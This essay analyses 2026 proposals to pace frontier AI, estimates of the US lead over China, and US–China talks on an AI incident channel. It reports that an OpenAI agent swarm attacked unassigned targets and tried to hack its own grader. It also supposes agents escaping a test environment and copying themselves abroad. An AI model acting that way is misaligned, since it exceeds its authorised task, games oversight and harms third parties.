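In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which gave new force to the idea of deliberately slowing AI down. That summer, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In September, the head of Anthropic proposed a plan under which democracies could slow down only by as much as they led China. Policy might now depend on the size of the American lead, which until then had been mostly a talking point.

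### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study during it. Two things have since changed his mind. First, he says AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them.

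The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

He does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

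1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law.
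3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

The limit applies to the second step. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", almost exactly the phrase that Jake Sullivan used about chips in 2022. Sullivan treated a large lead as the goal, while Amodei wants one partly so that American companies can slow down without falling behind.

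Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put the American lead at well under a year. By his own rule, democracies cannot gain that much time unless they widen the lead first or get China to slow down too.

His sequel in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the industry. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would begin voluntarily following parts of the framework.

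He was firmer about China in the sequel, where he described the third step as seeking coordination with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His position is consistent, but it makes the third step harder, since the dispute over chip controls had already stalled the Geneva talks.

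### Support from companies, refusal from both governments

Amodei's main rivals, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quickly backed him, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI as well, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman was worried about losing control of AI and about one person or company gaining too much power through it.

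Trump refused. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). He also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Mint, *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*). Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In June, however, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) had quoted him as saying that China was "trailing substantially". David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, has put the lead at only six to nine months, so that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The United States could give up some of a substantial lead, but if every month counts, it should worry a good deal about selling H200s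 to China.

Beijing also criticized the plan, saying it came from a "Cold War playbook". The phrase more probably came from the foreign ministry than from Xi, to whom Alberto attributes it, because Chinese presidents seldom answer foreign executives in person. Global Times, a party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and to exclude China from global governance.

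The first half of that complaint is fair, since the plan does call for democracies to stay as far ahead of China as they can, but the second half leaves out the third step. Beijing had not rejected the underlying worry, since Xi had asked governments in July to prevent loss of control over AI. It objected to an American company setting the terms.

### Critics of the plan

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. It was preparing to go public, telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and beating OpenAI. A leader gains if everyone agrees to hold their positions. The sequel partly answers him, because a law would bind Anthropic too, but a company that drafts a law's outline can still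 shape it to suit itself.

Others think the plan is too weak. Some safety researchers expect that even if a careful company spent a lead of a few months entirely on safety, the risk of AI taking over would remain high, and that reducing it substantially would take two or three years. Other critics want to stop development entirely.

It is also unclear what companies would have to do. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) supports developing the idea but says no one knows what it means or how to enforce it. He expects governments to attempt it anyway once the speed of progress frightens them, and worries that they will pick a bad mechanism if nobody has worked out a good one. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". Limiting the growth of capabilities would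 require an agreed way to measure them. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but companies can improve their models without using more of it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He says Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, or why models should matter more than factories, energy and alliances. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard sees little reason to assume that Americans would still control it.

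The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* supports part of this. Armed forces take years to learn to use a new technology effectively in battle, so a lead of a few months gives them almost no advantage. The exception may be hacking, including Amodei's botnet example, because a model can be used for it without new military equipment or training.

### Percentages that make the gap look small

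Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about 3% to more than a year, largely because they use different units. Stanford University's AI Index compares models by their scores on Arena, a site where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464, a gap of 2.7%. Stanford's researchers concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

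The percentage means very little. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters and the starting point is arbitrary. If the scale began 1,000 points higher, the same two models would be 1.6% apart. What a difference of 39 points does tell us is how often users would prefer the American model:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

That preference is real but modest, and it reflects what ordinary users can judge. Two models may both answer an everyday question well, and most people cannot tell which would be better at running a week-long research project.

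ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. The gap is probably shrinking, but these percentages do not show how long it would take China to catch up.

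### Gaps measured in months

A more useful measure of the lead is how long ago an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. For this kind of comparison, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that did not take all the same tests.

A reply in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) gives a recent example of the gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scores 162 on the index. The first American model to pass that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, six months earlier. Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months across many models. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model.

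The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, runs its own evaluations, partly on private tests that developers cannot train for. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5, although DeepSeek had compared it with much newer American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did much worse in hacking, software and abstract reasoning. CAISI also found that the gap was widening, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed it steady. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so its finding deserves the same caution as China Daily's.

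CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Kimi K3's hacking skills together. They published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the details:

| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
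| Flaws exploited all the way to full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 scored less than half as high, but CFR reads the same assessment as putting it only about six months behind, because progress in hacking has been very fast. In one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, so they would get less help with an attack than someone who downloaded Kimi K3 for free.

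Single tests can also understate the American lead. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that Mythos remained comfortably ahead on other measures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He added that the months are "denser now". If progress has sped up as much as Amodei says, a six-month gap in 2026 is a larger difference in capability than it was in 2024.

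Most careful estimates of the American lead therefore fall between four and eight months. These estimates compare publicly available models, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead.

### What following is worth to China

The figure of more than a year is ChinaTalk's December 2026 estimate of how far behind China would be if it could not learn from American work. ChinaTalk calls the benefit of that learning "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. The accusations of copying concern only one form of drafting. Chinese developers can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data and practice tasks months later at a much lower price.

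The calculation starts with chips. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP thinks this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation recovers half of that:

13 months − 6.5 months = 6.5 months

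This is close to the seven-month gap that Epoch AI observed. ChinaTalk combines the figures and concludes that China is 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if it were not following the American labs. It says following probably saves China rather more than 6.5 months, because IFP counted only distillation.

ChinaTalk uses this to examine a slowdown in which American companies limit their computing power. Each step up in capability needs several times more compute than the last, so giving some up costs less than one might expect. Sixteen is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If that rate held, and following went on recovering half of any lead, the result would be:

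| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Lead from compute alone | Lead after following |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

Under this simple model, American developers could give up three-quarters of their compute and still be about three months ahead. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such a slowdown would erase a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

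Delaying releases would affect the gap differently. If American companies held every new model back for six extra months of safety tests and Chinese developers carried on at the same speed, the gap between public models would shrink from seven months to one. But Chinese developers would also get the American models they learn from six months later. If that set them back by six months, the public gap would stay at seven months, and the American models held in-house would be further ahead than before. The delay would do nothing about the danger that worries Amodei most, which can arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

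These results depend on a few uncertain inputs, including the compute ratio of 16. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), which also argues that the United States has room to slow down, puts the American advantage at nine times for the two countries as a whole, but only about 3.5 times between one leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart. At 3.5 times, IFP's rate gives a lead of just under six months from compute alone. That is almost the whole observed gap, so little of it would be left to explain by Chinese developers following American ones. This matters because a follower that doesn't need the leader will not slow down when the leader does.

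The estimate of 6.5 months for distillation rests on little evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek ran with R1. It is now being tested, because Anthropic and OpenAI have begun hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If these defences hold and ChinaTalk is right, the gap should widen noticeably during 2027. ChinaTalk doubts that they will hold, because copiers can still see a model's coding actions when its reasoning is hidden.

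The weakest assumption is that the past relationship between compute and capability will continue. Amodei's speed limits are meant to restrict the use of AI in AI research, and past trends are a poor guide to what happens if American companies accept such a limit and Chinese ones do not. Chinese developers also say that their models are speeding up their research. Parrack's argument fits this case better. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times faster when the models are equally good. If he is right, an American developer with that much more compute could slow its research to a Chinese rival's pace and use the remaining compute for safety and security.

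Parrack adds that pacing might cause no net delay if it prevented accidents. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release. He also considers that China might pool its chips in one project while the United States could not, and that export controls might fail. His argument depends on chips staying scarce in China, so it also supports keeping the controls.

### How large a lead would be enough?

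Even a reliable estimate of the American lead would not settle the matter unless someone could say how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, kept hearing in Washington that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is always "the larger, the better". Anthropic, however, proposed in May 2026 to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. ChinaTalk estimates that this would require ending nearly all the help China gets from American work.

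Qian's explanation is psychological. Benchmarks have consistently shown China behind, yet people in Washington keep finding other reasons to think that it is about to win. She calls these the "but China" bundle and examines them one by one:

- China has many engineers, and some prominent researchers have returned from America. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
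- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips.
- China is said to have more data. But only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and developers increasingly rely on specialised training material, which China's industry has barely begun to produce.

She objects similarly to arguments based on Chinese companies' commercial success, their popular open models and the spread of AI through the economy. None of these, she argues, would let China overtake at the frontier during a slowdown, so they are poor reasons to reject one. If fear keeps changing what counts as being ahead, "get ahead first" can always be used to argue against regulation. Sullivan's formula has the same flaw, since it calls for a lead "as large as possible" without specifying when the lead would be large enough.

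Parrack's argument works best against people who fear losing the lead in frontier AI. Someone who cares about factories or the world market might accept all her facts and still worry. But pacing as she defines it slows only research and lets companies keep selling their existing models, so it should not do the United States much harm in those areas either.

### The danger of racing itself

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) examine the risks of racing. One is losing, since at most one country can win and it might be China. Another is war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each government may misjudge its strength, and a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. They doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over software its leaders regard as science fiction, but think the danger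 would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, especially during a crisis over Taiwan.

The third risk is that people lose control of AI altogether, a catastrophe that would spread beyond the country where it began. Building superintelligence carelessly is faster than building it safely, so a race favors whoever takes fewer precautions. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

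Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 that the United States gain a lead in AI and use it to work on safety, and Amodei now proposes a milder version. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes too much. It requires China not to attack while it falls behind, and then to accept American terms. It also requires the American government to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on advanced AI could help a would-be dictator at home.

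They don't think China is currently racing to superintelligence, but fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Noahpinion predicts instead that Beijing is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. The record so far does not clearly favour either prediction. By late 2026, American pressure had not led Beijing to order a huge training run, or to accept limits on AI that it would otherwise have refused.

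Rendall and colleagues put most of their hope in safety research, which a country can share without a treaty or inspectors. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because it did not want a Soviet bomb to go off by accident. The comparison is good but incomplete, since methods that make an AI system follow instructions reliably also make it more useful, including to armies, whereas the locks did not make bombs more powerful.

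## The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 and the AI incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. Both governments confirm that they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. American officials also announced "joint guardrails" and a pledge on military AI, but Beijing's published account of the Shenzhen meeting contains neither.

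### Beijing, May 2026

According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an official from the outgoing Biden administration urged Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue with China that began in Geneva, but the team did not seem interested. That changed after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's state visit, they quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already had in many other areas.

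Chips attracted at least as much attention as safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was not on the White House's first list of 16 business leaders for the trip but boarded the president's plane when it refuelled in Alaska, according to Fudan University.

The leaders agreed at the summit to launch government talks on AI governance, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, and China announced the new dialogue after the visit. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, argues that the two governments had wanted different things from the Geneva talks. In its account, Chinese officials treated AI somewhat as they had once treated climate change, as a subject that could help hold the whole relationship together, while the Americans saw a specialised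 channel for managing risks. If that is right, Beijing benefits from the announcement itself, but the talks must reduce a risk before Washington benefits.

### Bessent's proposal and the September agreement

Senior officials did not take up the subject in earnest until four months later. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press story (Sedensky, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

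A finance minister is an odd choice to lead talks on AI safety, but Bessent already ran the trade negotiations with He, and Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity had put the Treasury in charge of pooling information about software flaws. Bessent also favoured modest, voluntary guardrails, in an administration divided over whether to regulate AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

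Trump then played down the subject. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). On the morning of the summit, 24 September, he wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice).

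Hours later Xi used his speech at the White House to call for AI development that is "always under human control". In the talks, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he proposed working together against misuse of AI and asked the two countries to use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". The last phrase is a polite complaint about export controls.

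Xi and Trump were closer on AI than they sounded. Xi asked for dialogue and human control, but he did not publicly propose any limit on how fast either country develops AI, and Beijing had already denounced Dario Amodei's plan for such a limit. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave things as they were therefore had some basis.

Each government published its own list of results. The American wording in the table comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

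| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel "for SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel "for AI incidents" |
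| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

Apart from terminology, the lists match closely enough to count as a real agreement, and it is better documented than most in this field. The word "next" suggests that both governments counted the New York talks as the first exchange. They also announced that, in a separate agreement, their armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

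### What the incident channel could do

The agreement takes up one sentence in each list. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House had not given a start date, defined which incidents would justify using the channel, or said what information the two sides would share.

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model and several hundred of its agents escape the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Some of them break into a Chinese cloud company that stores hospital records.

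1. Engineers at the Chinese company see thousands of intrusions from rented American computers. They cannot tell whether the cause is an accident, a criminal gang or the NSA.
2. The developer discovers the escape and tells Washington. This could take days, since the administration's arrangements with AI companies are voluntary.
3. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report. They tell Beijing that it was an accident, which internet addresses the agents are using, and that the developer is shutting them down.
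4. Chinese officials pass the addresses to the cloud company, which blocks them. They also have a reason to advise their leaders against retaliating.

The channel would be most useful at the fourth step. Without a message, Beijing might find it safest to assume that the United States had attacked Chinese hospitals, and a counter-attack could be under way before anyone in Washington knew what had happened. Sending a warning also does the sender little harm beyond some embarrassment.

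However, Beijing could not easily check the message, because a government that had ordered the attack might send the same one. The best proof would be the developer's records of what the agents did. Washington, already worried about model copying, would be unlikely to share them, because they would also reveal how a secret model works and which software flaws it had found.

The channel could not stop the agents either, since only the developer or the companies whose computers were running them could do that. If some agents had copied themselves to machines in a third country, both governments might have to ask that country for help. And if a criminal were running an open-weight Chinese model, Beijing might know no more about it than Washington did.

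The third step depends on which incidents count as serious. In New York Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of "serious incidents". OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might not meet either description, yet it helped to prompt Amodei's plan. Officials would spend their time on ordinary hacking if the threshold were low, but would report an incident only after it had become a crisis if it were high. The published agreement does not oblige either side to send or answer an alert.

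Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on its staff and on how much each government prioritised it. The two countries have had trouble with crisis communication before. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The earlier AI talks set a discouraging precedent. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva talks as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes that channel's collapse after the change of president mainly to its staffing. A similar mismatch would do more harm in an emergency, because a diplomat who receives a list of hijacked computers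 still has to find an engineer who can use it.

### From artificial to super intelligence

On 29 September, four days after the White House announced that Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence", Trump made it compulsory for his own government through Executive Order 14434 (Mills 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and must not "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. The order exempts existing regulations and contracts, as well as documents that follow the wording of a statute. Hindustan Times published the full text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

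Trump's official reason is that current systems "far exceed" what anyone imagined when American scientists named the field seventy years ago. He had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. The Hindustan Times saw the order as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump signed the order a few hours after discussing the risks of AI over lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders.

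Most of the analysts in The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* were unimpressed by the new name. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing" and noted that AI developers have a strong incentive to use grand words for their products. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, thought the term exaggerates what AI can do and doubted it would catch on.

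Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "superintelligence". On 6 December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word's meaning was still causing confusion and that some agencies still used "AI". Trump has described people who avoid the new term as "the enemy". On 4 December he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

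The new word complicates the talks with China. If "SI" means AI of any kind, the incident channel covers everything from a faulty chatbot to a swarm of escaped agents. The sense researchers usually give the word would limit the channel to systems far beyond human ability, which would exclude nearly every incident so far. Paul Triolo had expected the first exchange to deal with basic terms, such as what a frontier model is, and the ambiguity of "SI" makes that harder. Beijing avoids the problem by keeping to "AI", although Trump said in November that Xi likes his term.

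### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group in New York, that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and help to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before their release, which was more ambitious than anything in the September lists. Such an exchange could be valuable even if the two governments agreed on nothing else, because each would learn what the other looks for in a dangerous model.

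Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On 19 November the presidents met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the negative factors it had introduced.

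The two sides gave very different accounts of what the leaders said about AI. China's official account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Claim about the Shenzhen meeting | Who made it | In Xinhua's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xi | Yes, as Xi's position |
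| Some minimal limits on AI would be good | Trump, to NBC, 19 November | No |
| The two leaders will set "joint guardrails" | Trump, at the White House, 20 November | No |
| People must be involved in major military actions | Bessent, to CNBC, 20 November | No |

Xinhua did report an agreement in Shenzhen, but it concerned drawing up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the relationship as a whole.

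Trump gave few details about the guardrails. When NBC asked what the minimum would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026), a report by the Hong Kong site HK01. The next day he still gave no date, form or content for any rules. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) nevertheless treats the announcement as a significant change for a president who had always argued that regulation would help China. It also mentions domestic reasons for the change. A series of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown opposition to unlimited data centres in the midterm elections.

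Trump had also told the other leaders at APEC on 19 November that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation", though he added that "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, according to Yonhap's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. His opposition is compatible with the guardrails, which he described as something for "the two of us", because he objects to international bodies that might bind the United States. Xi prefers the United Nations and the new organisation in Shanghai. An arrangement between only the two largest powers would suit Trump better, and would make it harder for Xi to argue that AI should not belong to a few countries.

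It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue met in November as planned. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor the reports of what he and Trump said afterwards mention a dialogue session. The Korea Times had taken "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting. If both governments count that hour-long meeting, which also covered trade, Taiwan, Iran and drugs, then the dialogue took place, though hardly in the form Bessent had described.

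The two leaders agreed on a Board of Trade in May, at the same summit as the AI talks. It first met by video on 13 November, and an agricultural working group was due to follow, according to The Straits Times. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the newspaper that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on easy subjects could build trust. Starting with easy subjects is sensible for the relationship, but it leaves AI until later, and the incident channel would be most useful before the two countries trust each other.

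### The pledge on military AI

Bessent called the agreement on military AI one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. He described it in several ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and they do not mean the same thing:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
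- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

If a general orders an attack by drones that choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the last version because a person launched the operation, but it breaks the first because the drones decide whom to strike. It breaks the middle version only if each strike counts as a major action. Armed forces in both countries are interested in such weapons, so the wording matters a great deal.

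Beijing's account does not confirm the pledge in any of these forms. Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control is compatible with it, but he had been making that point since 2023, and it does not mention the armed forces. In Lima in 2024, each government published almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons. Until Beijing publishes a similar statement about the 2026 military pledge, the evidence for it is an American report of a conversation. The Chinese government might have agreed privately and seen no advantage in publishing the pledge, or Bessent might have made a general remark by Xi sound firmer than it was.

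Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he argued that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyber attacks. If he is right about the danger, those models would be a good first subject for the incident channel.

### A beginning or a show?

People who think the talks matter mostly make modest claims for them. Chen said in September that a notification mechanism would set a precedent for other countries. Before the New York talks, Samm Sacks of New America told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point, though she expected limited results. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and added that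 Chinese officials worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. That worry is reasonable, since China requires security assessments before public release, and it gives Beijing its own reason to want the channel.

Li Yan directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. Writing for HK01 after the Washington summit, Li called the dialogue "only a beginning" and suggested a system of risk warnings and incident reports, with agreed red lines for high-risk behaviour. Li described AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody wants to stop alone, and asked whether the two countries could find a way to control the pace of development together. This idea is close to the last step of Amodei's plan, which Beijing had dismissed days earlier. The article is not policy, but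 researchers at state institutes seldom stray far from what officials will tolerate, so it suggests that people in Beijing can at least discuss pacing in public.

Sceptics can point to how little the meetings produced. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the September visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". A CNN analysis relayed by the Greek site Newsbomb compared it unfavourably with the summits of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, which helped bring about real cuts in nuclear weapons. The analysis suggested that a comparable result for AI might limit development or let each country inspect the other's industry. The comparison is a little harsh, since Reagan and Gorbachev had more than a decade of arms control agreements to build on, while American and Chinese officials had hardly begun to discuss AI.

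CNN also pointed out that Chinese officials expect to negotiate results at length before a summit, so that their leader knows what he will announce. This is a good reason to trust the September agreement, which Bessent and He had prepared in New York. It is also a reason to doubt that Trump and Xi settled joint guardrails in an hour in Shenzhen. By Trump's account, they had not discussed what the limits would be.

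The sceptics are right about the results so far, but their comparison with arms control sets the bar too high for an incident channel. Such a channel needs a few officials on each side who know whom to call, some shared idea of what to report, and an occasional test message. The two governments don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, or to slow it down. By early December, more than two months after the leaders agreed to set up the channel, neither government had publicly named the officials or defined the incidents.

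### What was due in Miami

Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. Most of the unresolved issues concerned trade. They still had to settle the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about the trade truce, which they had extended only until 10 January 2027. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

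Trump had not said whether the AI guardrails would be ready by then. The incident channel needed staff and a definition. Miami would also be Beijing's first chance at a summit to put the military pledge in writing.
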